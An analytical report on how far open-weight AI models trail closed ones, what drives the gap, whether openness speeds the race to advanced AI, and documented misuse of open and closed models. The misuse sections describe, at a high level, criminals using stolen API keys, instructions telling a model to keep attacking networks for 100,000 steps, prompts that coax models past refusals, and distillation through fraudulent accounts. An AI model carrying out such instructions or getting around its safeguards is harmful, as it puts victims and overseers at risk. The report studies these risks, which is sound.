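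When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap between open and closed models was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, as the matching closed model aged and no better open model appeared. Suppose a new open model comes out every six months and is always two months behind on its release day. The gap then grows from two months to eight before each new release, and averages five. Quoting only release-day figures therefore makes open models look three months closer than the year-round average does.

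The measure also shows only how long open models took to catch up in the past. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a three-month-old closed model, but open models might take two months or ten to match Fable 5.2.

### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI calculated the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months. Its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was an average of three months. Both estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks.

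Part of the answer depends on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By this generous test, the average gap between open and closed models is four months. It grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

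The choice of tests matters even more. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4–6 months behind closed models on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each of a series of scores, such as 50% and 55%. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. But researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private questions, which would exaggerate the gap.

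CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar contrast. CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, ran the Chinese open-weight model on a public set of programming problems, where it scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test may also be harder, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all of the wider gap. Easy tests can hide large differences in ability. On one set of school mathematics problems, for example, both models scored above 98%.

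Benchmarks may also miss qualities that matter at work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. No model was reliably good enough, but the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on its selection of benchmarks, yet its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

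The gap between open and closed models also varies by skill, and governments watch it most closely in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025.

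In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6–7 months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on its index of cyber skills, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview (165). The estimate may differ from AISI's only because the tests were different. But AISI had warned that GLM-5.2's results came before open models had matched the unusually large jump in April, and by October they still hadn't quite matched it.

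Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. It used another method, comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
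| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same comparison | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
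| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | One index | 3 months (6 for American models) |

These figures are for the best open model on any hardware. The gap is wider for someone with a single server. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

### Is the gap closing?

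In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the gaps on one popular index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the forecast. When he repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks in *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's measurement of the gap for 3 December was 93 days.

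Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A leading company gets ahead by inventing a new kind of model, and then others work out how it did so. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the era of reliable agents. The firm says the catch-up time has halved with each new kind of model, but this trend is based on only three eras and depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2, which came out soon after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's tests, kept its lead for six months.

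Open models can catch up faster with the first model of an era while staying just as far behind the newest one. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Mozilla's figures also show a low point around that time, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The evidence doesn't support the idea that the gap is steadily closing.

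### The models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates use a closed model's release date, but the company has the model earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, it had that level of ability 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind Fable 5 by release date, would then be 291 days behind what Anthropic had internally.

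That overstates the difference a little, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it. A fair comparison would use the date each model finished training, but companies rarely disclose this. Closed developers also keep some models off the market for safety or commercial reasons, and outsiders can't test those. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the published estimates, and it matters most if companies use their unreleased models to speed up their own research.

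### Dependence on chips, clouds and data

A small gap would not by itself mean that power had spread. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that talk of openness often hides how few companies control the resources used to build AI. People can usually change ordinary open-source software and rebuild it on a laptop, but anyone who downloads a large AI model still depends on the few companies that supply chips and cloud computing. Making a comparable model takes far more of both, along with data and paid human labour.

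Those companies can also gain when other people use open tools. Meta and Google, for example, created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that most developers have used to build AI models. Developers who learn these tools produce work that fits easily into the companies' systems, and the companies can adopt outsiders' improvements without paying for them. In a later article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the same three researchers accept that open models let outsiders inspect AI and build on it, but deny that this is enough to break up concentrated power.

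Good evidence supports the dependence they describe. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with enough information about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

However, the companies at the open frontier have changed since 2023. The start-ups Moonshot and Z.ai have come within months of much richer American firms. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) is also critical of the leading companies' power, but it suggests that firms that start by using open models may learn enough to catch up. That seems truer of well-funded firms than of the general public. A start-up that learns to build models can become a competitor, but it will probably still buy its chips from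 Nvidia.

Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) largely accepts the criticism and calls for public investment in digital infrastructure. A publicly funded developer could keep publishing models after a company no longer had a commercial reason to, but it would need a budget comparable to the company's and would have to buy chips from the same few suppliers.

### How an alternative limits prices and control

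Defenders of open release can reply that customers benefit from having a choice of models even if they can't build one. Suppose a museum wants to transcribe its archive of old letters. Running an open model would cost $2,000, while a closed model would make fewer mistakes and save $1,500 in checking, so its owner can charge at most $3,500. If a better open model reduces that saving to $500, the most the owner can charge falls to $2,500. The museum then pays $1,000 less without training a model or switching to the open one.

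Falling prices fit this argument. Running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models, though cheaper computing and competition among closed developers must also have helped.

Open models limit the control that closed developers have over their users. If every closed developer refused to serve a newspaper, it could still use an open model and would lose only the difference in quality between that model and the best closed one, so the threat of refusal would be weaker. But the threat could grow even if open models stayed four months behind. If AI started to improve twice as fast, the same four-month lag would mean twice as large a difference in ability.

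The reply is therefore strongest for ordinary work, where an older model is good enough, and weakest for work that needs the best model available. A six-month-old model may not be enough for a bank defending itself against hackers who have a newer one. Anthropic can decide which organisations get Mythos because no open model is yet a full substitute for it. And as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) points out, users of open models also have unequal expertise and computing power, so some can make much better use of these models than others.

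### Why companies give models away

The alternative also lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing competitive models, which cost a great deal to train. Companies publish them mainly because they make money from something else. Nvidia and the cloud companies are the clearest examples. Amazon, which owns the largest cloud business, published Ergo on 1 December 2026 and can earn money when people rent its computers to run it.

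A company can also hurt a rival by releasing a model for free. If the price of models collapses, a rival that depends on selling them may lose a great deal, while a company that earns nothing from such sales loses little.

A strong open model is good advertising for a young company. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 listing to $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times that revenue. CAISI's figures don't show how much of the rise came from open releases, but few foreign investors or programmers would have taken much notice of Z.ai without them. Investors who pay such a price will eventually want large profits, which may be easier to earn from closed models.

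Governments may also support open developers because a country gains influence over which technology foreign companies use when those companies build on its models. The House chairmen want Washington to support open developers for this reason.

### Meta's record

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. A year later it released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so the largest rivals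 could not use the models freely.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. The model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6.

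Meta may have been sincere about safety, but it stopped publishing its best model when it had one, Muse Spark, that was stronger than the open competition, which is also when a model becomes worth selling. Once other developers publish models of equal ability, keeping Muse Spark closed prevents very little harm, so safety becomes a weaker reason for doing so. If Meta published it at that point, safety would look like the better explanation for having withheld it.

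Other companies are selective too. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service, and OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed. Companies seem most willing to publish a model when they have something better to sell or don't sell models at all, so users can't count on getting a company's best model for free.

### What distillation contributes

Open developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic sells Claude and wants tighter controls on distillation, so it has an interest in making the practice look widespread and effective.

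Open developers seem to save a lot of computing by following the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Distillation could explain part of the saving, as could published research and better training methods, which any developer can use. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, yet DeepSeek also makes some of the best open models. Either it relied more on its own research or it learned from other companies' models.

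Where distillation matters, it makes open developers depend on the companies they are trying to catch, because they can't collect a model's answers and train on them until its owner releases it publicly. A company that restricts access to its best model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, slows this kind of copying as well as misuse. The restriction also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it cares more about that or about preventing misuse.

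### Chinese developers and the November chip rule

In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Users of those seven models therefore depend on a few Chinese companies for the next model. If those companies had stopped publishing on 3 December 2026, and everyone had needed a replacement from an American developer, the gap would have immediately grown from 93 days to 177.

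Chinese developers might stop releasing their models openly if Beijing forbade it, if investors demanded more revenue, or if they ran short of chips. The United States has made a chip shortage more likely. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the hardware without importing it.

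If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the earlier example, each new open model is two months behind when it appears. Releasing one every twelve months instead of every six would raise the average gap from five months to eight. With less computing power, new models would probably also be further behind at release. Other developers' releases could partly fill the longer wait, but Chinese developers may face the same shortage.

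The rule may keep China further behind in AI, as its supporters want. It would also weaken American closed developers' main competition from downloadable models, letting them charge more and refuse customers more easily. American open models could prevent this, but the best of them is now Ergo, which Amazon can stop updating if the model no longer helps it sell computing.

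## Does open release speed up the race or slow it down?

Weaker competition from Chinese open models might let America's closed developers spend longer on safety, which would be a benefit if open release speeds up the race to AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks openness could leave the leading developer no time for safety work, but the economist Li Gan finds that complete openness would make every developer slow down.

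### Open early, closed late

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) mainly discusses the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects that, in the short term, this will spread existing techniques to more people at little cost. The benefit is small because AI researchers were already publishing most of their work.

Over a longer period, openness also affects how much companies invest. A company that has to give away its discoveries earns less from them, so a law or custom that made everyone publish might slow AI down. But companies would still have some reasons to invest. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if other mines copy the method. Bostrom thinks progress would probably speed up if just one laboratory chose to publish more than is good for its profits, since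 its rivals could use its work and keep their own discoveries secret.

His main worry is the final stage before AI surpasses people. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a control system after the rest of its AI works. With a ten-month lead, it can do this and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it must skip the work or let a rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes an AI run much more slowly causes the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards.

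Bostrom thinks almost any kind of openness is desirable in the near term. Closer to advanced AI, it depends on what developers share:

| What developers share | Likely effect close to advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Brings rivals closer together and makes it harder to pause |
| Data | Similar, but many data sets are useful for only one application, and some contain private information |
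| Safety methods | Good, unless they reveal too much about how to build the AI |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because they help society prepare but can intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good, because rivals who trust the leader have less reason to cut safety |

The point about data comes from a note in the 2016 version of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

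A developer could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later, as Sutskever privately proposed for OpenAI in January 2016. Bostrom sees some sense in this, because early discoveries would probably have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But openness is desirable partly because it commits a developer to sharing the benefits of AI, and nobody can rely on that commitment if the developer can change its mind. Anyone who had counted on OpenAI's early promises would have been disappointed by 2023.

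Bostrom also doubts Altman's argument that many AIs would keep a bad one in check, because developers who build on the same published code may end up with AIs that share the same flaw. But he thinks outsiders could help with safety, since a team can probably fool itself more easily about its AI's safety than about the AI's abilities, which are simpler to test.

### When every lab publishes everything

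In the main version of Gan's model, the labs race and keep their discoveries private. In another version, every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. All the labs then reach each level of capability at the same time, so a lab can't improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster.

Publishing also makes each lab weigh the full danger it creates. Suppose there are three labs, and moving them all forward by a month would add 0.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A lab that works in private moves only itself forward by a month, which adds 0.2 points. In Gan's model, getting the money a month sooner is worth 0.25 points of risk, so the lab speeds up. If it had to publish the same work, all three labs would move forward by a third of a month. The risk would still rise by 0.2 points, but the lab would gain only a third of a month, worth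 about 0.08 points. It would therefore hold back, as the three labs would if they decided together.

If the labs kept their discoveries private but speed no longer helped them win the prize, the takeoff period would last 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Publishing everything would lower that chance to 6%, the same level as under the best common rule.

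However, openness would need enforcing, as would a limit on speed, because a lab that secretly withheld an important discovery would be ahead of everyone else.

### Why the two arguments disagree

Bostrom's point about investment contains part of Gan's mechanism, because a company that can't profit from its discoveries has less reason to hurry. Bostrom also thinks a commitment to share the benefits of AI could make the race less intense, much as a windfall clause might. The two differ mainly over how much developers share. In Bostrom's race, they share much of their knowledge but one can still finish first, while in Gan's they share everything up to the end and so finish together. Partial openness may therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness, since it brings rivals level but still leaves a large prize for whoever finishes first.

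Gan also assumes a fixed number of labs that all understand the danger, while Bostrom expects openness to bring in more competitors, some of them careless. Gan's formulas can be used to estimate how much damage one careless lab would do. Suppose it ignores the danger and puts 95% of its computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, while the other two labs stop their capability research completely. Because all three labs share the careless lab's findings, they get through the takeoff period in just under 21 months, with a chance of catastrophe between 66% and 75%, which is only slightly better than the race.

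Real releases fall far short of Gan's ideal, as Gan acknowledges, first because they come late. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). In Gan's model, a ten-day head start improves a lab's odds against an otherwise equal rival by only 2.5%, while a six-month head start improves them by 57%. But Moonshot's head start was longer than ten days, because it had already been using its discoveries to develop K3.

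Rivals also learn little from weights about how to train a better model. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did name two changes to K3's design, which it says helped make its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Rivals can try those changes, but they rarely get the training data, which the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv considers the most important part, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

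Most importantly, the leading companies can learn from what Moonshot publishes while keeping their own best models and methods to themselves, so they keep racing each other.

Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals. If American labs published their findings, developers in other countries could use them without joining any agreement to slow down. The labs could instead share findings only with each other, but that would be a private research pool, and they would have to prevent leaks. Gan's result is therefore a better argument for a research pool with strict rules than for publishing weights.

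### Why Alexander changed his mind

In a 2015 Slate Star Codex post objecting to open AI, Scott Alexander told a story about an atomic bomb that needs no uranium. Anyone can build it from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake destroys half the world. Its inventors worry that one country might monopolise nuclear weapons, so they send instructions to every household, and within a week someone makes such a mistake.

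In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander explained why that objection no longer applied in the same way. He and other critics had not known how much AI would depend on computing power and training. They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier lab. Someone who downloads weights today can use the model but can't improve on it the way a frontier lab could, because that also takes chips.

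Alexander is now neutral about open weights, though he doubts they will last. He thinks the closed developers' lead of about six months would give them time to warn people about a dangerous new kind of AI before an open version appeared.

According to Bostrom, if chips are the main obstacle, openness favours governments and companies that can afford a lot of them, but if one last idea is enough, openness favours small groups that happen to think of it. Moonshot expects that it would release models half as often without Nvidia's chips, which suggests that chips matter a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He wants tighter controls on selling them, which would also protect Anthropic from competition.

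The difference between using a model and improving on it is less clear when the model can do AI research. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that Moonshot said K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 at optimising the programs that run on AI chips. A developer with plenty of chips could use K3 to get more out of them. Open weights may therefore help a well-equipped company catch up while doing little to turn a hobbyist into a competitor.

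This would matter most if the leading closed developers agreed to pause. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic are closer rivals to each other than any open developer is to either. If both stopped under a rule that did not bind Chinese companies, the best open model might reach their level in about four months, judging by the recent average gap. That is less than the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. Catching up might take longer than four months, though, because open developers would have no newer closed models to distil or imitate.

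### The reaction to Kimi K3

When Moonshot launched K3, some people thought open models would slow AI down, while others used the launch to argue for going faster. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, called open-weight models "decelerationist" because they "deter AI capex", meaning spending on things like data centres. The idea is that companies will invest less in a model if someone else is likely to give away one that is almost as good. Ball meant this as a criticism, and OpenAI has a lot to lose from free competition. But someone who thinks the race is too fast could see lower investment as an advantage.

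Some investors seemed to share Ball's expectation. The Nasdaq share index fell by about 1% as they sold shares in companies such as Nvidia and Intel, according to The Week's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley*. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that financial analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise. Cheaper AI can increase total spending if people use much more of it. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run short of computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

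David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, drew a different lesson. He complained about blocked data centres, state regulations and proposals to make developers get approval before releasing frontier models, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought K3 might make the government question its pre-release reviews of American models. So an open model could speed up the race by making precautions look pointless, even if competitors learned nothing from its weights.

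That argument for dropping precautions depends on K3 having changed the competition. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six. A preliminary estimate put its overall ability exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If so, K3 gave the government little reason to change its policy, despite the attention it attracted.

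OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing hard before K3 arrived. The week it came out, OpenAI lifted some usage limits, and Anthropic extended a 50% increase in the weekly allowance for its coding assistant. *Kimi逼得两大巨头改变定价？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, describes these changes as part of an existing fight over customers. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. K3 may have added to the pressure, but companies can fight a price war without racing to build more capable AI.

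Outsiders can't tell whether K3 sped up the race without knowing whether any company shortened its safety tests or brought forward its next training run in response. Companies haven't published the internal schedules from before and after the launch that could show this. The American government had also forced Anthropic's best models off the market a month before the launch, which makes it harder to separate K3's effect on the debate from the effect of their removal.

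The fall in share prices, the pause in subscriptions and Ball's comments all came before 26 July, when K3 was still a paid service and its weights had been promised but not yet released. An equally cheap and capable closed model from China might have caused much of the same alarm. If one appears and politicians and investors react the same way, the main cause was probably Chinese competition rather than openness.

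## Has open release increased misuse so far?

Open release could do harm even if it had no effect on the race to AGI, because anyone can download the models, including criminals. Criminals do use AI, including open-weight models. But a crime that involves an open model isn't necessarily a result of open release, since the criminal might have done the same thing with a search engine, an older program or a ChatGPT account.

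### What a release adds to existing risks

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an open model only repeats facts about a virus that are already on Wikipedia, for example, its marginal risk is close to zero. They suggest assessing the risk in six steps:

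1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse in spite of these defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They apply these steps to fake sexual images of real people who haven't consented. The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures. People have long used Photoshop for this abuse, and users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with techniques older than today's image models. The main defence is to take the images down, which the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates across websites.

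Open image models have made non-consensual sexual imagery a worse problem because people can fine-tune them to produce sexual images of a particular person. Once someone shares the adapted model, others can use it without technical skill. The owner of a closed image model can block such requests, but many open models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Websites can still remove the adapted models and the images, though abusers may move to anonymous or encrypted services. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable and point to several incidents with real victims.

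Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about finding security flaws in software. Hackers had automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. In February 2024, they knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model to automate the work, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better AI models wouldn't much change the balance between attack and defence. AI has become far better at hacking since then, so their judgement may be out of date.

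Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not fully covered the steps. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but they can't show on their own that open models add to it. (Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which was then publishing its best models, or for Hugging Face.)

The result also depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose each of ten new open models lets criminals carry out 5% more successful attacks than the one before. Each release looks almost harmless compared with the last, but together the ten increase successful attacks by 63%. A developer might reasonably compare a new model with those already available, but a government deciding whether to allow open release at all should compare the total effect with a world that has no open models.

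### Child abuse images and Grok

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns images of child sexual abuse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports the same and cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get these images removed. Several researchers, including Bengio, worked on both publications, so the findings are not independent.

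Open release has very probably increased the number of illegal images, though nobody knows by how much. Offenders who use a closed service leave a record with a company that can call the police, which they can avoid by running an open model on a private computer. Earlier alternatives also took more skill or gave worse results. Even though open models are the most common tool, they haven't necessarily caused all the harm, because some offenders would have used another one.

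Closed services can cause the same kind of harm if the company doesn't use its control over the model to prevent it. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok needs no installation, so many people who would never have set up an image model at home could use it.

The abuse of Grok weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but it doesn't make open image models any safer. xAI could change Grok for every user at once, which no developer can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

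### Criminals who prefer closed models

In September 2026, the British defence and security think tank RUSI reported in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal activity involving AI had used closed models. RUSI still worries about open models because they are nearly as capable and easier to misuse.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose models the criminals used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to help target about fifty organisations. In another, a French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that runs political campaigns.

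The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to the customer. Anthropic says thieves want these keys because they can sell them, run attacks at someone else's expense, and make the activity look as if it came from the key's owner. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying but failing to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released.

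People who go to this much trouble to use Claude evidently think it is better than an open model they could download for free. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly found hackers using software that automatically opens large numbers of accounts, so that they could use the premium versions of commercial models anonymously. Closed models are usually more capable than open ones and don't require users to own expensive chips, advantages that probably matter to criminals as much as to anyone else.

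However, this preference could change if the best closed models become very hard to misuse. Criminals may then settle for open ones that are several months behind. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attributes this partly to their safeguards, though Fable had also been on sale only since June.

Criminals already seem to be considering open-weight models. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, particularly among skilled members, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Some members ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. But tricking models into ignoring their safety rules was still the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it rose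 by about three-quarters.

Bitsight measured what criminals talked about, which may differ from what they did. For example, mentions of ransomware on the same forums fell by 49%, and Bitsight thinks part of the fall came from police action and criminals moving to private channels. Criminals can also buy cheap access to open or commercial models without running the models themselves. A reseller on the forums offered GLM for less than a twentieth of the official price, along with commercial models.

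### What an open model adds to an attack

A service sold as an unrestricted AI for hackers was actually an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act as if it had no restrictions. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the service's leaked code. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid for access. It summarised public articles about computer security, but its advertised ability to write viruses that change their own code didn't exist, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. A count of crimes involving open models might include this service, though its marginal risk was close to zero.

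In a more serious case, hackers sent the full instructions for an automated attack to a decoy server, which the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI model. The model was supposed to look for vulnerable computers, break into them, steal data and install software that generates cryptocurrency for the attackers. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

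The hackers wanted any capable model that somebody else was paying for. They looked for servers where companies run their own models and for systems connected to companies' paid accounts with AI developers. Open release therefore gives them more models to steal, because some companies run downloaded models on badly protected servers. This has little to do with removing safeguards. But the hackers' instructions also included a long passage meant to persuade a commercial model not to refuse, so they would probably have carried on without open models. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so this case doesn't show how much damage a real model would have done.

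In the most worrying case in Google's report, criminals had found a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems and planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw would have let anyone with a stolen password get past the second security check. Google is highly confident that the criminals used AI, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe they used Gemini, its own model, but it doesn't say which model they used, so the model could have been open or closed. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

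### Scams and propaganda

Most of the evidence on AI and fraud comes from OpenAI. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers advertised on social media and used a chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. They then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thinks the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate mainly on what the scammers had typed.

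A scam like this doesn't need a frontier model, because an open model that fits on a laptop can write a love letter. Scammers who lost access to ChatGPT could probably switch to one without much difficulty. That doesn't mean open models have increased fraud, since scammers who can use both open and closed models may choose whichever is more convenient. OpenAI also found that advertising seemed to be an important reason people responded to the dating agency, and neither kind of model supplies advertising.

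The same report contains rare evidence of open models being used in a propaganda campaign. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit reports on the work, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, most of them Chinese, running on the organisation's own computers.

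OpenAI doesn't say that these models replaced ChatGPT in the operation against the prime minister, and an organisation with hundreds of staff could have planned it without AI. The refusal may have delayed the planners, but it didn't stop them. OpenAI learned of the other models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

### Thousands of models that don't refuse

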